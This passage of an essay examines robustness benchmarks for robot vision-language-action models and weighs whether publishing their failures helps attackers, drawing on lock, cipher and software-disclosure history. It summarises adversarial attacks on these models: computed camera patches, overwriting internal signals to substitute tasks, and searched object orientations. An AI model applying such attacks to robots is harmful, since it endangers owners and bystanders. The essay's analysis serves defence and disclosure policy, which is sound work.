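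Much of the progress probably came from better models in general, and LIBERO-Plus made it visible. *Ontology-Grounded World Models* lists π0.5 at 84.6%, while its predecessor, π0, scored 53.6%. The company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5 in April 2025, six months before LIBERO-Plus appeared, so the benchmark cannot have guided the model's original design, though later fine-tuning may have raised its score.

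Total scores can also mislead someone choosing a robot. ΔWAM's total is eight points higher than the retrained OpenVLA-OFT's, but it succeeded in 60.9% of the camera tasks, compared with 92.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. A workshop with a loose camera bracket should therefore prefer the retrained OpenVLA-OFT.

### Whether the gains carry over

Developers cannot train on every change a robot will meet, so the repair claim is stronger if improvements carry over to conditions outside the training data. Some improvements do. StellaVLA gives its model a structured demonstration of the task along with the instruction. This raised success over a similar model, StarVLA-OFT, by 23.5 points with moved cameras and 14.7 points with altered starting states, without training on either change. The gain was only 0.1 points with altered object layouts, because the demonstration described positions that no longer matched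 the scene. *AgenticRoboRL* found that a stage of reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error practice, improved results in all seven LIBERO-Plus categories by 2.2 to 7.0 points without using LIBERO-Plus for training.

The perturbation channels that Xie and colleagues left out of retraining provide a more direct test. Retraining raised the OpenVLA model's success rate from 47.1% to 68.1% on the text changes included in retraining and from 44.9% to 55.8% on those left out, a gain about half as large.

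For images, success rose from 47.0% to 51.3% on changes used in training and from 68.56% to 68.63% on new ones. The new changes had barely hurt the untreated model, which scored only 70.25% on unaltered tasks, so there was almost nothing to repair. This part of the test therefore provides little evidence either way on whether visual robustness carries over.

*RobustVLA* reports that BYOVLA, an existing method that edits distracting regions out of the camera image, improved success by 4.0 points on average under visual changes and by 0.0 under all other changes. This is unsurprising, since editing an image cannot correct problems elsewhere, such as an unsteady motor. A supplier's claim of "robustness" is therefore uninformative unless the supplier specifies which changes it covers.

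Results for π0.5 on another benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, support the same point. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), π0.5 succeeds about 96% of the time when the instruction is reworded or the objects look different. It succeeds 20.8% of the time when objects swap places, and 0.75% of the time on an unfamiliar task in a familiar scene. A buyer who had seen only a score in the mid-eighties on LIBERO-Plus would not have expected those two low results.

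A public test may draw effort away from whatever it omits. LIBERO-Plus has no category for errors in the commands sent to the motors. In the RobustVLA experiments, π0's success rate fell to 52.4% when such errors reached 2.5% of the largest allowed value, and to zero at 5%. A developer who cared only about the total LIBERO-Plus score could ignore this weakness. Liu, Guo and colleagues found relatively few studies of attacks on robots' long-term memory and networks, and they warn that the number of papers on a weakness does not measure its danger. A standard based on the existing literature would have the same gaps. Secret tests can have them too, but fewer people can point them out.

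### Public categories and hidden test items

If developers can see every test item, they can prepare for those items and little else. A team that keeps adjusting its model and checking the score will gradually fit the model to the test, even if it doesn't cheat and never trains on a test case.

A common answer is to publish the test categories and keep the individual items secret. Xie and colleagues did this only in part, because they held out some channels but described them in the paper, so the next team can train on all of them.

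Car safety testing offers a more durable arrangement. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their star ratings, publishes its protocols free of charge, including those it introduced for 2026. The protocols describe the crash-avoidance scenarios and the ranges of conditions. Carmakers submit predicted results across a range, and Euro NCAP chooses which of them to verify on a track. Carmakers know the kinds of test in advance but not which conditions Euro NCAP will check, so their safest preparation is to make the car work across the whole range.

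Random checks of this kind catch broad weaknesses better than narrow ones. If a system fails at a fraction f of the possible points and the testers pick n of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Ten checks have a 65% chance of catching a system that fails at 10% of the points, and just under a 10% chance of catching one that fails at 1%.

Hiding the items causes problems, mostly for the people who check the test. If the LIBERO-Plus tasks had been secret, nobody outside the organisation could have found the faulty instructions or conflicting labels. A developer who disputes a failure cannot reproduce it. Developers may also have to give the organiser their model or a way to run it, and a company that guards its model closely may refuse. Secrecy also weakens over time, because every score a developer receives reveals a little about the items.

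Organisers can recover some of this by publishing each set of items after use and replacing it with a new one. Outsiders can then check old results, though an error may already have affected a purchase or a rating. The organiser has to pay for new items each round and show that they are as hard as the old ones. It would cost less to combine a public part that anyone can run and criticise with a smaller hidden part drawn from the same categories. A large gap between a developer's two scores would suggest that the developer had prepared for the public items.

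### Why a fixed list is not a security test

Hidden or public, a fixed set of items measures how a robot copes on average. An attacker is interested in the worst case. If S(c) is the robot's success rate under condition c, the two quantities are:

robustness score = average of S(c) over the conditions in the test

security = lowest S(c) over the conditions an attacker can bring about

Suppose a robot works with its camera in 99 of 100 positions and always fails in the other one. Its score of 99% is very good for an owner worried about accidental bumps, but an attacker who finds the failing position can make the robot fail every time.

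The usual procedure for LIBERO-Plus runs each of its 10,030 tasks once. This is enough for a reliable average success rate, but a single failure does not show whether the robot would consistently fail under the same condition or was just unlucky.

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that fixed perturbation suites "underestimate risk". Whether an attack works depends on the robot's pose, the viewpoint, the lighting, the arrangement of objects and how uncertain the model is at that moment. A change that does nothing while the robot's arm is at rest may cause a collision when the arm is reaching past someone. The paper therefore recommends adaptive tests, which search these circumstances for failures instead of averaging over them, and use each result to choose what to try next, as a determined attacker would.

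The survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues is about robots with a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. Some of these robots carry out only the actions that the world model predicts will be safe, so an attack that corrupts the prediction can get a dangerous action approved. Liu, Chen and colleagues want testers to record the prediction, the safety decision and the actual outcome of every attacked episode, so that they can count how often the robot approved an unsafe action. They found no public benchmark that supplies all three. They also want testing to continue after the attack ends, because a robot that learns from experience may have stored the corrupted episode and keep acting on it.

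The survey relies on earlier studies and does not compare fixed and adaptive tests directly, so it does not measure how much fixed tests underestimate risk. It is hard to dispute that they do, since an average safety score can never be lower than the worst score it includes. The amount will vary from robot to robot.

Adaptive tests are harder to standardise than fixed ones. A search that finds no failure in a thousand attempts might have found one in the next thousand, so a result means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it. Two robots may also face different conditions, because each search adapts to the weaknesses of the robot being tested. For outsiders to repeat the test, the organiser would have to publish the search program, its starting point and the number of attempts allowed. Anyone could then run that program against any robot model they can get hold of, and it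 would find failures that aren't on any published list.

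## The argument that published failures help attackers

A program that hunts for a robot's failures works equally well for a tester and a saboteur. People who favour caution make the same point about the whole literature on robot failures, including plain lists of conditions. Their argument has five premises:

1. Attackers lack some of the information they need.
2. A published taxonomy supplies it.
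3. The failures it describes also occur on robots in use.
4. Attackers can act on it before owners can repair their robots.
5. The resulting harm is serious.

Publication does damage only if all five conditions hold, and how well they hold depends on what a laboratory publishes. It might publish only the observation that a dim lamp can make a robot fail, a table ranking a model's weaknesses, or a finished file that anyone can use to attack the model.

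### A dim lamp, a ranked table and a ready-made file

The argument fails for lighting, because someone who wants to confuse a camera-guided robot hardly needs a researcher to suggest turning off the light. A worried owner can also guard against this by covering the light switch. Dimming the light may not even work. In the *RobustVLA* experiments, π0 succeeded in 94.3% of simulated tasks with altered lighting and 96.0% without.

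The same experiments also produced a ranked table of 17 changes. π0 did worst with dead pixels in the camera image (20.8% success), a constant bias in the motor commands (23.0%), random errors in those commands (31.4%) and an outside force on the arm (37.1%). Motion blur and irrelevant objects barely affected it. As with the LIBERO-Plus results, a saboteur learns which changes aren't worth trying, so the first two premises are plausible here.

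To cause most of the worst failures in the table, an attacker would need access to the robot's camera or controller. A bystander can push the arm without that access, but could easily think of doing so without reading the table.

The 17 figures come from simulation, so the ranking may not apply to a robot in use. The team also tested a physical arm with changed lighting, extra objects, disturbed motors, degraded images and garbled speech. On one task, π0 trained with 25 demonstrations succeeded every time under normal conditions and 37.5% of the time under these disturbances, so the general weakness also exists outside the simulator.

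The effectiveness of repair varies just as much from one disturbance to another. The team's retraining method raised π0's success rate with dead pixels from 20.8% to 93.8%, but with an outside force it rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. On the physical task, the method reached 92.5% using the same 25 demonstrations, while ordinary training on 100 demonstrations reached 65.0%. Owners could therefore fix some weaknesses fairly easily once they knew about them, but would have to live with others.

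The case for caution is strongest for attacks published as ready-made files. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) computed image patches that cover about 5% of what the camera sees. They needed access only to the parts of the model that encode images and text, and did not need to know which robot it controlled. With a patch in view, OpenVLA failed every simulated task, compared with about 25% with no patch and 47% with a patch of random noise.

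The 53-point gap between the computed patch and random noise is a fair measure of how much the file helps an attacker. The gap was similar for OpenVLA-OFT, which failed 65% of the time with the computed patches and 14% with noise. π0 was more resistant to the computed patches, failing 46% of the time with them and 19% with noise.

The weak point in this case is that such a file may not work on a robot in use. The team inserted the patches directly into simulated camera images. For the two models with a wrist camera, it used a separate patch for each view because it could not work out how a single patch would look from both cameras as the arm moved. A single sticker on a real table may therefore work less well.

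The survey by Li and colleagues rates the potential consequences as critical in driving, factories and healthcare, moderate to high in homes, and moderate for service robots in public spaces. It rates the usual level of human supervision as high in healthcare and low in homes and public spaces, so the robots that strangers can most easily approach are mostly not the ones that could do the most damage. Driving is the exception, with critical consequences and low to medium supervision. The survey team based these ratings on its own judgement, not on accident records.

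### How researchers justify publishing

*RobustVLA* states that it introduces no new attack techniques. This answers the premise that publication supplies what attackers lack, but only for tools. The paper also ranks weaknesses, and that ranking is what a saboteur would take from it. The retraining method published with the table is a better defence of publication, because it bears on how quickly owners can repair their robots.

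Xu and colleagues are more candid, acknowledging that they provide a way to make the patches and that people could misuse similar methods. They have also released their code. They justify publication by arguing that exposing the weakness will encourage defences. They therefore concede that the paper gives attackers some help, and they rely on repairs to make up for it.

The proposed defence, retraining OpenVLA's image encoder, is partial. After retraining, the patches still caused failure in 66% of tasks, while failures without a patch rose by less than two percentage points. Against two older patch attacks, the retrained model failed 78% and 61% of the time, down from about 97% for both.

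Those older attacks also suggest a reply that the ethics statement leaves out. Attackers could already make OpenVLA fail 97% of the time, so the new patches added less than three percentage points. But the older methods required access to all of the model's parameters and were hard to use on other models. The new paper mainly helps attackers by letting them attack more targets with less access.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* had to answer a standard question from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, about the safeguards for any released data or models with a high risk of misuse. The study had shown that someone able to overwrite a model's internal signals could make it carry out a different task from the one requested. The model π0.5 followed the substituted task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. A physical arm did so in 26 of 26 attempts with one pair of tasks, and in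 18 of 26 when the requested and substituted tasks were swapped.

The team answered that its files work only with separately licensed robot models that users must obtain themselves, and that it did not intend the files for attacking real robots. In an appendix, the team adds that an attacker would need white-box access and that it released no deployment-ready policy or control software. These replies address whether the finding applies to robots in use.

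The licences are a weak barrier, since π0.5 is public. The need for white-box access is a much stronger one. Anyone who can rewrite a robot's internal signals while it is working can probably send it commands directly, so the published method would add little.

However, the conference's question is about data and models, and a saboteur may not need either. The same paper's abstract describes a policy that puts soup in a basket but drops it on the floor if someone moves the basket five centimetres. Anyone who reads this can act on it without downloading a file. The appendix discusses the weakness as a hazard that owners should test for before deployment.

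In the impact sections for RoboStressBench, Wu and colleagues warn that perception errors could lead to unsafe movements and rule out using the benchmark for surveillance or biometric identification, but they do not discuss people who want the robot to fail. The omission may be reasonable for a list that includes transparent cups and cluttered tables, which are familiar and occur by accident. It would be less reasonable if a list of ordinary conditions could guide a deliberate attack.

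### Whether ordinary changes can guide an attack

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested this by searching three kinds of ordinary change in the LIBERO simulator for the worst case. They rotated an important object to any orientation, as if someone had knocked it over. They moved a light around the scene, within limits that kept it from blinding the camera. They also laid an everyday picture or a barcode on the table without covering any of the objects.

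The team first chose the settings at random, then had a program search for the settings that did the most harm. The program had no access to the models' internals and needed only to run them and observe the outcome. It tried 10 settings in each of 50 rounds, and the whole study ran on one graphics processor. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. UniVLA is another open model, trained partly on internet video.

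| Model | Unchanged | Turned object: random / searched | Light: random / searched | Picture: random / searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56 / 83 | 38 / 63 | 33 / 71 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42 / 68 | 26 / 48 | 21 / 56 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 / 88 | 12.5 / 34.5 | 14.3 / 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35 / 86 | 5 / 12 | 12 / 46 |

The results suggest that a list of failures can be harmful even if everything on it is natural. A picture on the table made π0.5 fail 12% of the time when it was placed at random and 46% of the time when the program chose its position. The conclusion about the dim lamp also depends on the model. Even the worst light the program found had little effect on π0.5, but OpenVLA failed 63% of the time.

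For π0.5, most of the danger in a taxonomy would come from exact settings, and comparatively little from category names or average failure rates. An attacker who chose one of the three kinds of change and its settings at random would make the model fail about 17% of the time. Knowing that turned objects work best would raise that by about 18 points, to 35%, and knowing the right orientation would raise it by another 51, to 86%.

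Those settings have to be quite precise. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 failed 98% of the time with objects turned to the orientations the search found. When the researchers spread the orientations ten times as widely around the worst ones, failures fell to 18%, the same as with random orientations. Spreading out the picture's position cut failures from 75% to 17%. A saboteur tipping over a cup by hand in a real kitchen might easily miss the damaging orientation.

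Some of the failures with turned objects may also have little to do with the model's perception, because the search could choose any orientation and a cup on its side may be harder for any robot to pick up. Liu, Ruan and colleagues attribute the failures to weak spatial reasoning, but the failure rate alone cannot separate the two explanations. They also applied all three kinds of change to a physical arm, which failed and often moved in a jerky, unstable way. However, they tested only one arm on three tasks, which is too few to establish how often a setting found in simulation would make a robot fail in a different room.

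The search also found settings that the developers could use for training. After the team retrained π0.5 on them, worst-case failure rates fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for turned objects, from 12.3% to 6.3% for lighting and from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures. The failure rate under ordinary conditions rose by only one percentage point. Attackers and defenders can therefore both gain from the same finding, and whether publishing it reduces harm depends on how much each gains.

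### The break-even condition

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p₀ without the publication and p₁ after reading it. Publication also leads owners to repair a share f of the robots, and the attack never works on a repaired one. An attack on a robot picked at random then succeeds with probability p₁(1 − f), so publication lowers the expected harm from each attempt when:

p₁(1 − f) < p₀

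Rearranging this gives the share of robots that owners must repair:

f > 1 − p₀/p₁

The numbers in the next two examples are invented for illustration. In the first, a laboratory reports that a common warehouse robot fails in dim light. The report raises vandals' chance of success from 20% to 22%. If owners then repair 30% of the robots, the chance falls to 0.22 × 0.70, or about 15%. Publication lowers the harm, as it would at any repair rate above about 9%.

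In the second example, the laboratory releases a finished attack file, which raises the chance of a successful attack from 5% to 60%. Owners repair half of the robots, so the overall chance is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%, six times what it was before. Owners would have to repair about 92% of the robots to bring it back to 5%.

Both examples assume that repair works completely, which retraining seldom does. If an attack still succeeds with probability r on a retrained robot, the condition becomes:

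p₁(1 − f) + r × f < p₀

Even if every owner installs the new model, publication lowers harm only if r, the new model's failure rate under attack, is below p₀, the original model's failure rate when the attacker hasn't seen the publication. The measurements for π0.5 don't meet this condition if that attacker would choose settings at random. With turned objects, the retrained model failed 56.8% of the time in the worst case, compared with 35% for the original model under random settings. The figures are 24.3% and 12% for pictures, and 6.3% and 5% for lighting, which are too close to separate. The patches that Xu and colleagues made show the same pattern. The repaired OpenVLA failed 66% of the time, compared with 47% for the unrepaired one with random noise.

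The conclusion reverses if attackers can run the search themselves. Their chance of success with turned objects is then already about 86%, and publishing the settings cannot raise it much. Retraining half the robots would bring the average down to about 71%. People who accept the same measurements can therefore disagree about publication because they assume different things about what attackers could do without it.

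The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. It includes the chance that an attempt succeeds but not the number of people who try, and a widely reported weakness may attract people who would otherwise have done nothing. It gives all successful attacks the same weight, however much harm they do. It also applies only if attackers pick robots at random. If they can tell which robots still run the old model, they will target those, and repairing the others will protect only the users of the repaired robots.

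The effect of publication also changes over time. In the warehouse example, no robot has been repaired on the day of publication, so the attacker's chance first rises from 20% to 22% and falls below 20% only as robots are repaired.

Publication may not be the only way to get robots repaired, either. Suppose the laboratory in the warehouse example had told the manufacturer privately, and owners had repaired 25% of the robots as a result. An attack would then succeed 0.20 × 0.75, or 15.0% of the time, slightly less than the 15.4% after publication. A fuller comparison, where n is the number of attempts and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for withholding and publishing, is:

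n₁ × p₁ × (1 − f₁) < n₀ × p₀ × (1 − f₀)

Even this version of the argument counts only attacks. Retraining a robot to cope with a moved camera or a knocked-over cup also prevents accidents. If accidents are far more common than sabotage, publication could make people safer overall while making attacks somewhat more successful. That benefit is much smaller for a computed patch, because one won't appear by accident.

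### What happened when researchers disclosed software flaws

Software security offers some evidence, especially on the number and timing of attacks. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. On average, the flaws with patches attracted the most attacks. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks on it, but releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike that later subsided.

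The spike probably occurs because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, while many users have yet to install it. A robot company that announces a model retrained to cope with moved cameras would similarly reveal that its old model is vulnerable to them. Telling the company first does not entirely prevent this, because the repair itself discloses the flaw.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that researchers disclosed fully with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and spread to more targets, but the total volume of attacks was no greater. This supports the concern that publication speeds up attacks more than the concern that it creates new attackers. An owner who needs six months to retrain a robot would still be worse off if the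 attacks came in the first month.

Neither study randomly assigned flaws to be published or kept secret, so part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves. Both also concern software that vendors can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that, for this reason, lessons from software may not apply to AI research. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because a good fix exists and is easy to distribute. With AI research, whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard it is to get that remedy to everyone who needs it.

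Robot models do badly on the last two counts. Li and colleagues conclude that most known attacks on VLAs have no principled countermeasure and that most defences lack formal guarantees. They also warn that each update can degrade previously safe behaviour without anyone noticing until something fails. Owners therefore have another reason to test a retrained model for some time before installing it.

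However, robot owners have some remedies that software users lack. Without waiting for a new model, they can bolt down a camera, put a guard around a work surface or keep strangers away from the machine. These measures work against a bumped camera or a picture on the table, but not against a weakness in how the model interprets a spoken instruction.

### When attackers can search for themselves

Researchers have directly measured attacker uplift for AI systems by testing them with and without descriptions of software flaws. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent based on the language model GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them with the public description and 7% without it, an uplift of 80 percentage points.

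That experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old. Its logic still applies, and improvements in AI have two opposing effects. An agent that can turn a short description into a working attack makes plain descriptions more dangerous, since the reader no longer needs the skill to do it. But as agents get better at finding flaws unaided, the descriptions add less. If a later agent succeeded 90% of the time with a description and 60% without (invented figures), the description would add only 30 percentage points, even though both success rates had risen.

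For robot models that anyone can download, even a simple search program can do much of the work of finding settings that make them fail. On the Spatial suite, Liu, Ruan and colleagues began with random orientations that made π0.5 fail 18% of the time, and after 40 rounds the program had found ones that made it fail 93% of the time. The program used an existing search method and did not need a table of the model's weaknesses. If such settings were withheld, a competent attacker would therefore need little more than computing time to find some.

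Withholding finished attack files would hinder unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. A teenager who wants to stop a delivery robot may be willing to print a picture from the internet but not to set up a simulator to make one. The benefit of a finished file therefore falls fastest for skilled attackers, who needed it least. AI agents that can set up the simulator on request would reduce that benefit for everyone else too.

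A published search can still save a skilled attacker from looking in the wrong place. The program searched only three kinds of change that the researchers had picked in advance, so it could not have found that π0.5 was vulnerable to any other kind. Someone had to think of turning the objects before the program could test it. For an attacker who already has the computing power, a list of category names might be more useful than its modest level of detail suggests, because the attacker can use it to decide where the program should search.

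An attacker cannot run such a search on a secret model, and trying hundreds of settings on a physical robot in a hospital corridor would attract attention. A published failure could still be very useful to that attacker if it transfers from a public model to the secret one.

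## Security through obscurity in ciphers and locks

A company that keeps its robot's model secret hopes attackers will fail for lack of information. Makers of locks and ciphers had the same hope long before robots existed, and some of their secrets have since become public.

Security through obscurity means keeping a system safe by relying on attackers' ignorance of its design or flaws. One way to test for it is to imagine that an attacker learns everything about the system except its keys and passwords. If the system would still be safe, it doesn't depend on obscurity, even if the owner keeps the design confidential.

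Secrets differ in how hard they are to keep and to replace:

- **A key** or password is short, and its owner can change it in minutes. Keeping one secret does not count as obscurity.
- **A design** is known to the people who build and repair the product, and every unit sold contains a copy of it. Replacing it means making a new product.
- **A known flaw** remains in the product even if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet, and an attacker may find it independently.
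- **Operational details**, such as the times when a guard walks past, can leak easily, but a site manager can change them the next day.

The dispute over robot failures is mostly about known flaws. The principles people quote in it are mostly about designs.

### What the classic principles claim

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that a cipher system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks and devices, not the key. He reasoned that if many officers carried a secret codebook, the army could lose it in any battle, so in effect only commanders-in-chief could use ciphers that relied on one.

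Kerckhoffs disagreed with some military experts who replied that a cipher only has to hold for the three or four hours that orders matter. He pointed out that a besieged town's report to the relieving army stays sensitive longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every other message that uses the same key. Similarly, an attacker who spends a month on one robot may have little left to do for the next robot with the same model.

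Kerckhoffs himself disclosed weaknesses in ciphers that armies were using. He described a French war minister who received a coded dispatch without the key and asked a staff officer, who was also his son, to try to read it. The officer succeeded in a few hours. Kerckhoffs also announced a new method for breaking some widely used ciphers. He argued that exposing these weaknesses did not make him a bad citizen, since foreign enemies could easily exploit them.

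In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) states the modern version of the principle, that security must rest on the choice of keys alone and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Petitcolas also reads it more broadly to mean that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed the idea in 1949 as "the enemy knows the system".

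Shannon's maxim is that designers should assume the enemy knows the system, but an army can assume this and still classify its cipher. Kerckhoffs went further, urging the French war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly, students could share with anyone and neighbouring countries could copy. Neither rule implies that a published cipher is a good one.

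Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the case for openness to computers in a 1975 paper on protecting stored information, part of which Levchenko (2017) reprinted for students in *CSE 127*. Their principle of "open design" is that the design should not be secret. Reviewers can then examine it without weakening it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is adequate. They added that it is unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

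In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that people used to military security often disagree. These critics accept that protection must not depend on attackers' ignorance, but would still keep the design secret because secrecy makes a break-in harder and more likely to be detected. That argument has some force for robots, since an attacker who has to experiment on one in public may be caught.

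None of these principles settles what to do about a flaw in a product that people already own. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that the manufacturer should have built a robot that stays safe even if its design becomes public. If the manufacturer didn't, publishing the flaw may still harm the robot's owners. A learned model also has no obvious equivalent of a key that its owner could change after a leak.

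### Locks that owners could not update

Locksmiths argued about disclosure before Kerckhoffs did. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two of Britain's most trusted locks, made by Chubb and Bramah. The Bramah lock had been on display for about sixty years, with a prize of 200 guineas for anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it after roughly 51 hours of work over 16 days. When people worried that he was helping criminals, he replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them".

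In the terms of the robot security debate, Hobbs was claiming that attacker uplift was close to zero. He didn't measure it, and he had a commercial interest in the answer because he later sold locks in London. He also needed 51 hours to pick the Bramah lock, so probably few burglars could have repeated his work, whatever they already knew.

Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T Labs, revived the argument in 2003 with a paper on master-keyed locks. In a building with these locks, each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's master key opens all of them. Blaze showed that someone with one tenant's key, access to the matching lock and a few blank keys could make the master key.

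Some locksmiths objected to his publishing the weakness, and some said the trade had long known about it. If so, the trade's silence had kept it from landlords and universities that might have chosen different locks. That silence had presumably also kept it from some dishonest tenants, who could now read about it.

Owners could fit locks that resisted the attack or stop using a master key for sensitive doors, but either choice meant sending a locksmith to each door. The owner of a building with hundreds of doors might reasonably put this off for years. A robot company has an easier job if it can send a retrained model over the internet, but it faces much the same problem as the lock owners if every machine needs a stronger camera bracket.

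Blaze's paper therefore helped people who were about to buy locks more than people who already had them. It is hard to tell whether it led to more burglaries, because a thief with a copied master key leaves no broken lock as evidence.

### How often attackers can try, learn and share

Soldiers tend to believe in secrecy, while programmers tend to distrust it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tries to explain why both could be right. He asks how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can share what they learn.

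His example is a pit covered with leaves on a path to a house. A trespasser who has never been there may fall in. One who escapes will walk around it next time, and if he tells his friends, they will too. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. A hidden camera stays secret longer, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning where it is.

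Mass-market software is much easier to attack. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which permanently freeze the copy being attacked. A hacker with one copy has a one-in-twelve chance of choosing the safe route, but with twelve copies he or she can try every route and then post the answer online.

Swire developed the model further in a 2004 article. According to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, it also considers how much disclosure helps defenders. This produces four cases:

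| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A report that darkness confuses a camera belongs in the "public domain" box, since both sides probably knew it already. A finished attack file belongs under "military" or "information sharing", depending on how much owners can do with it. Retraining has partly worked so far, so the file falls somewhere between the two.

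For a single robot in a locked storeroom, all of Swire's variables favour secrecy, particularly about operational details. An attacker may get one chance before a guard intervenes, and may leave without knowing why the attempt failed. The owner can then move the robot or change the guard's rounds, so the next attacker has to start again.

A fleet of a thousand identical delivery robots is closer to the mass-market program. Strangers can approach them every day, see whether a trick worked and post a video of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and that each robot faces one attempt a year:

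average wait for the first success = 1 ÷ (attempts per year × chance per attempt)

For the single robot, this is 1 ÷ (1 × 0.02), or 50 years. For the fleet, it is 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.02), or 0.05 years, which is about 18 days. After that, anyone who hears about the trick can use it on the other 999. An attacker who can buy one of the robots and practise at home doesn't need to wait for chances in the street.

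In the 2004 version of the model, secrecy works better when defenders can identify one another and someone has the authority to put a defence in place everywhere. A company that owns and updates its whole fleet of robots can do this without telling the public, an advantage that sellers of ordinary software often lack. A manufacturer whose robots belong to thousands of shops and clinics can do the same only for repairs that it can install remotely. If the owners need to move a camera or keep visitors away, the manufacturer has to tell them, and with that many recipients the secret will probably get out.

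The model is hard to use precisely. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model ranks its factors as high or low without numbers. A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list called Swire's analogies between physical and computer security worthless because the two differ so much. That objection is weaker for robots, which are physical objects running copied software. An attack on a robot may carry the physical risks of trespassing, but once it succeeds, it can spread as quickly as a software exploit.

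*Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) discusses whether a system could gain some security by studying how an attacker probes it and adapting. A robot fleet that records failed attacks could in principle do this, which would give attackers a reason to keep their own methods secret.

### Why openness might make no difference

Advocates of open systems argue that defenders find more flaws when they can see the design, and opponents reply that attackers do too. Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that both are right and that, under certain assumptions, the two effects cancel out exactly.

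The proof comes from the theory of software testing. Testers find common flaws first and rare ones later. If flaw i turns up at rate Eᵢ, the chance that it is still undiscovered after t random tests is e^(−Eᵢt). Adding up the flaws that remain in a large program gives the approximate chance of a security failure on the next test:

E ≈ K/t

K depends on the quality of the original code, so twice as much testing roughly halves the failure rate. Now suppose the vendor keeps the code secret and this makes every flaw λ times harder to find. An attacker's chance on each attempt falls by a factor of λ. But the defenders' own t tests have achieved only as much as t/λ tests would have achieved on an open system:

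E ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The λ disappears. If λ is 5, a flaw that would have taken ten minutes to find takes fifty, for attackers and defenders alike.

This result assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent and follow the same distribution, that people find them at random, and that defenders fix them immediately. Anderson did not think real systems meet these assumptions, and he wanted the proof to direct attention to the ways they depart from them.

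Learned robot models violate the assumption that flaws are repaired immediately, since retraining seldom fixes them completely. In the extreme case where no repair is possible, testing doesn't help the defenders. An open system's failure rate stays at E₀, while a closed system's is E₀/λ. Secrecy then reduces the owner's failure rate by the full factor of λ, at least until someone finds a weakness and shares it.

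Other departures from the assumptions favour openness. Anderson observes that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the competitors and students who attack a product after its release. He adds, from his own team's experience, that vendors tend to keep quiet about flaws and repair them only when forced to, for example by television coverage. If secrecy lets a vendor test and repair less, the defenders' t shrinks and the calculation no longer balances.

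A determined attacker also has an advantage when a system has many rare flaws. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker needs only about a thousand hours to find one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand, or 0.1% of the total, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker uses.

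Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, used this kind of reasoning to argue that disclosure could do more harm than good. As Anderson reports the argument, if flaws really are unrelated, fixing one hardly makes the repaired software safer, while disclosing it makes unrepaired software trivial to attack. Rescorla also notes, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, that Anderson's earlier work on rare flaws does not address disclosure. Open design and disclosure are easy to confuse, but an open design may make flaws easier to find without determining what people should do with them.

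For robots, Rescorla's argument is stronger against publishing exact settings than against publishing broad weaknesses. Finding one damaging orientation of a cup may leave many others undiscovered, as in Anderson's example. But failures with moved cameras are related, and the retraining by Fei and colleagues removed most of them together.

### Secret ciphers in products people could buy

Manufacturers of several well-known products relied on ciphers whose designs they kept secret. The dates below are approximate because some designs reached insiders before they reached the public.

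| Product | Secret cipher dates from | Design became known | Secrecy lasted about |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeeLoq remotes for cars and garages | mid-1980s | 2006 | 20 years |
| MIFARE Classic travel and access cards | 1994 | 2007–2008 | 13 years |
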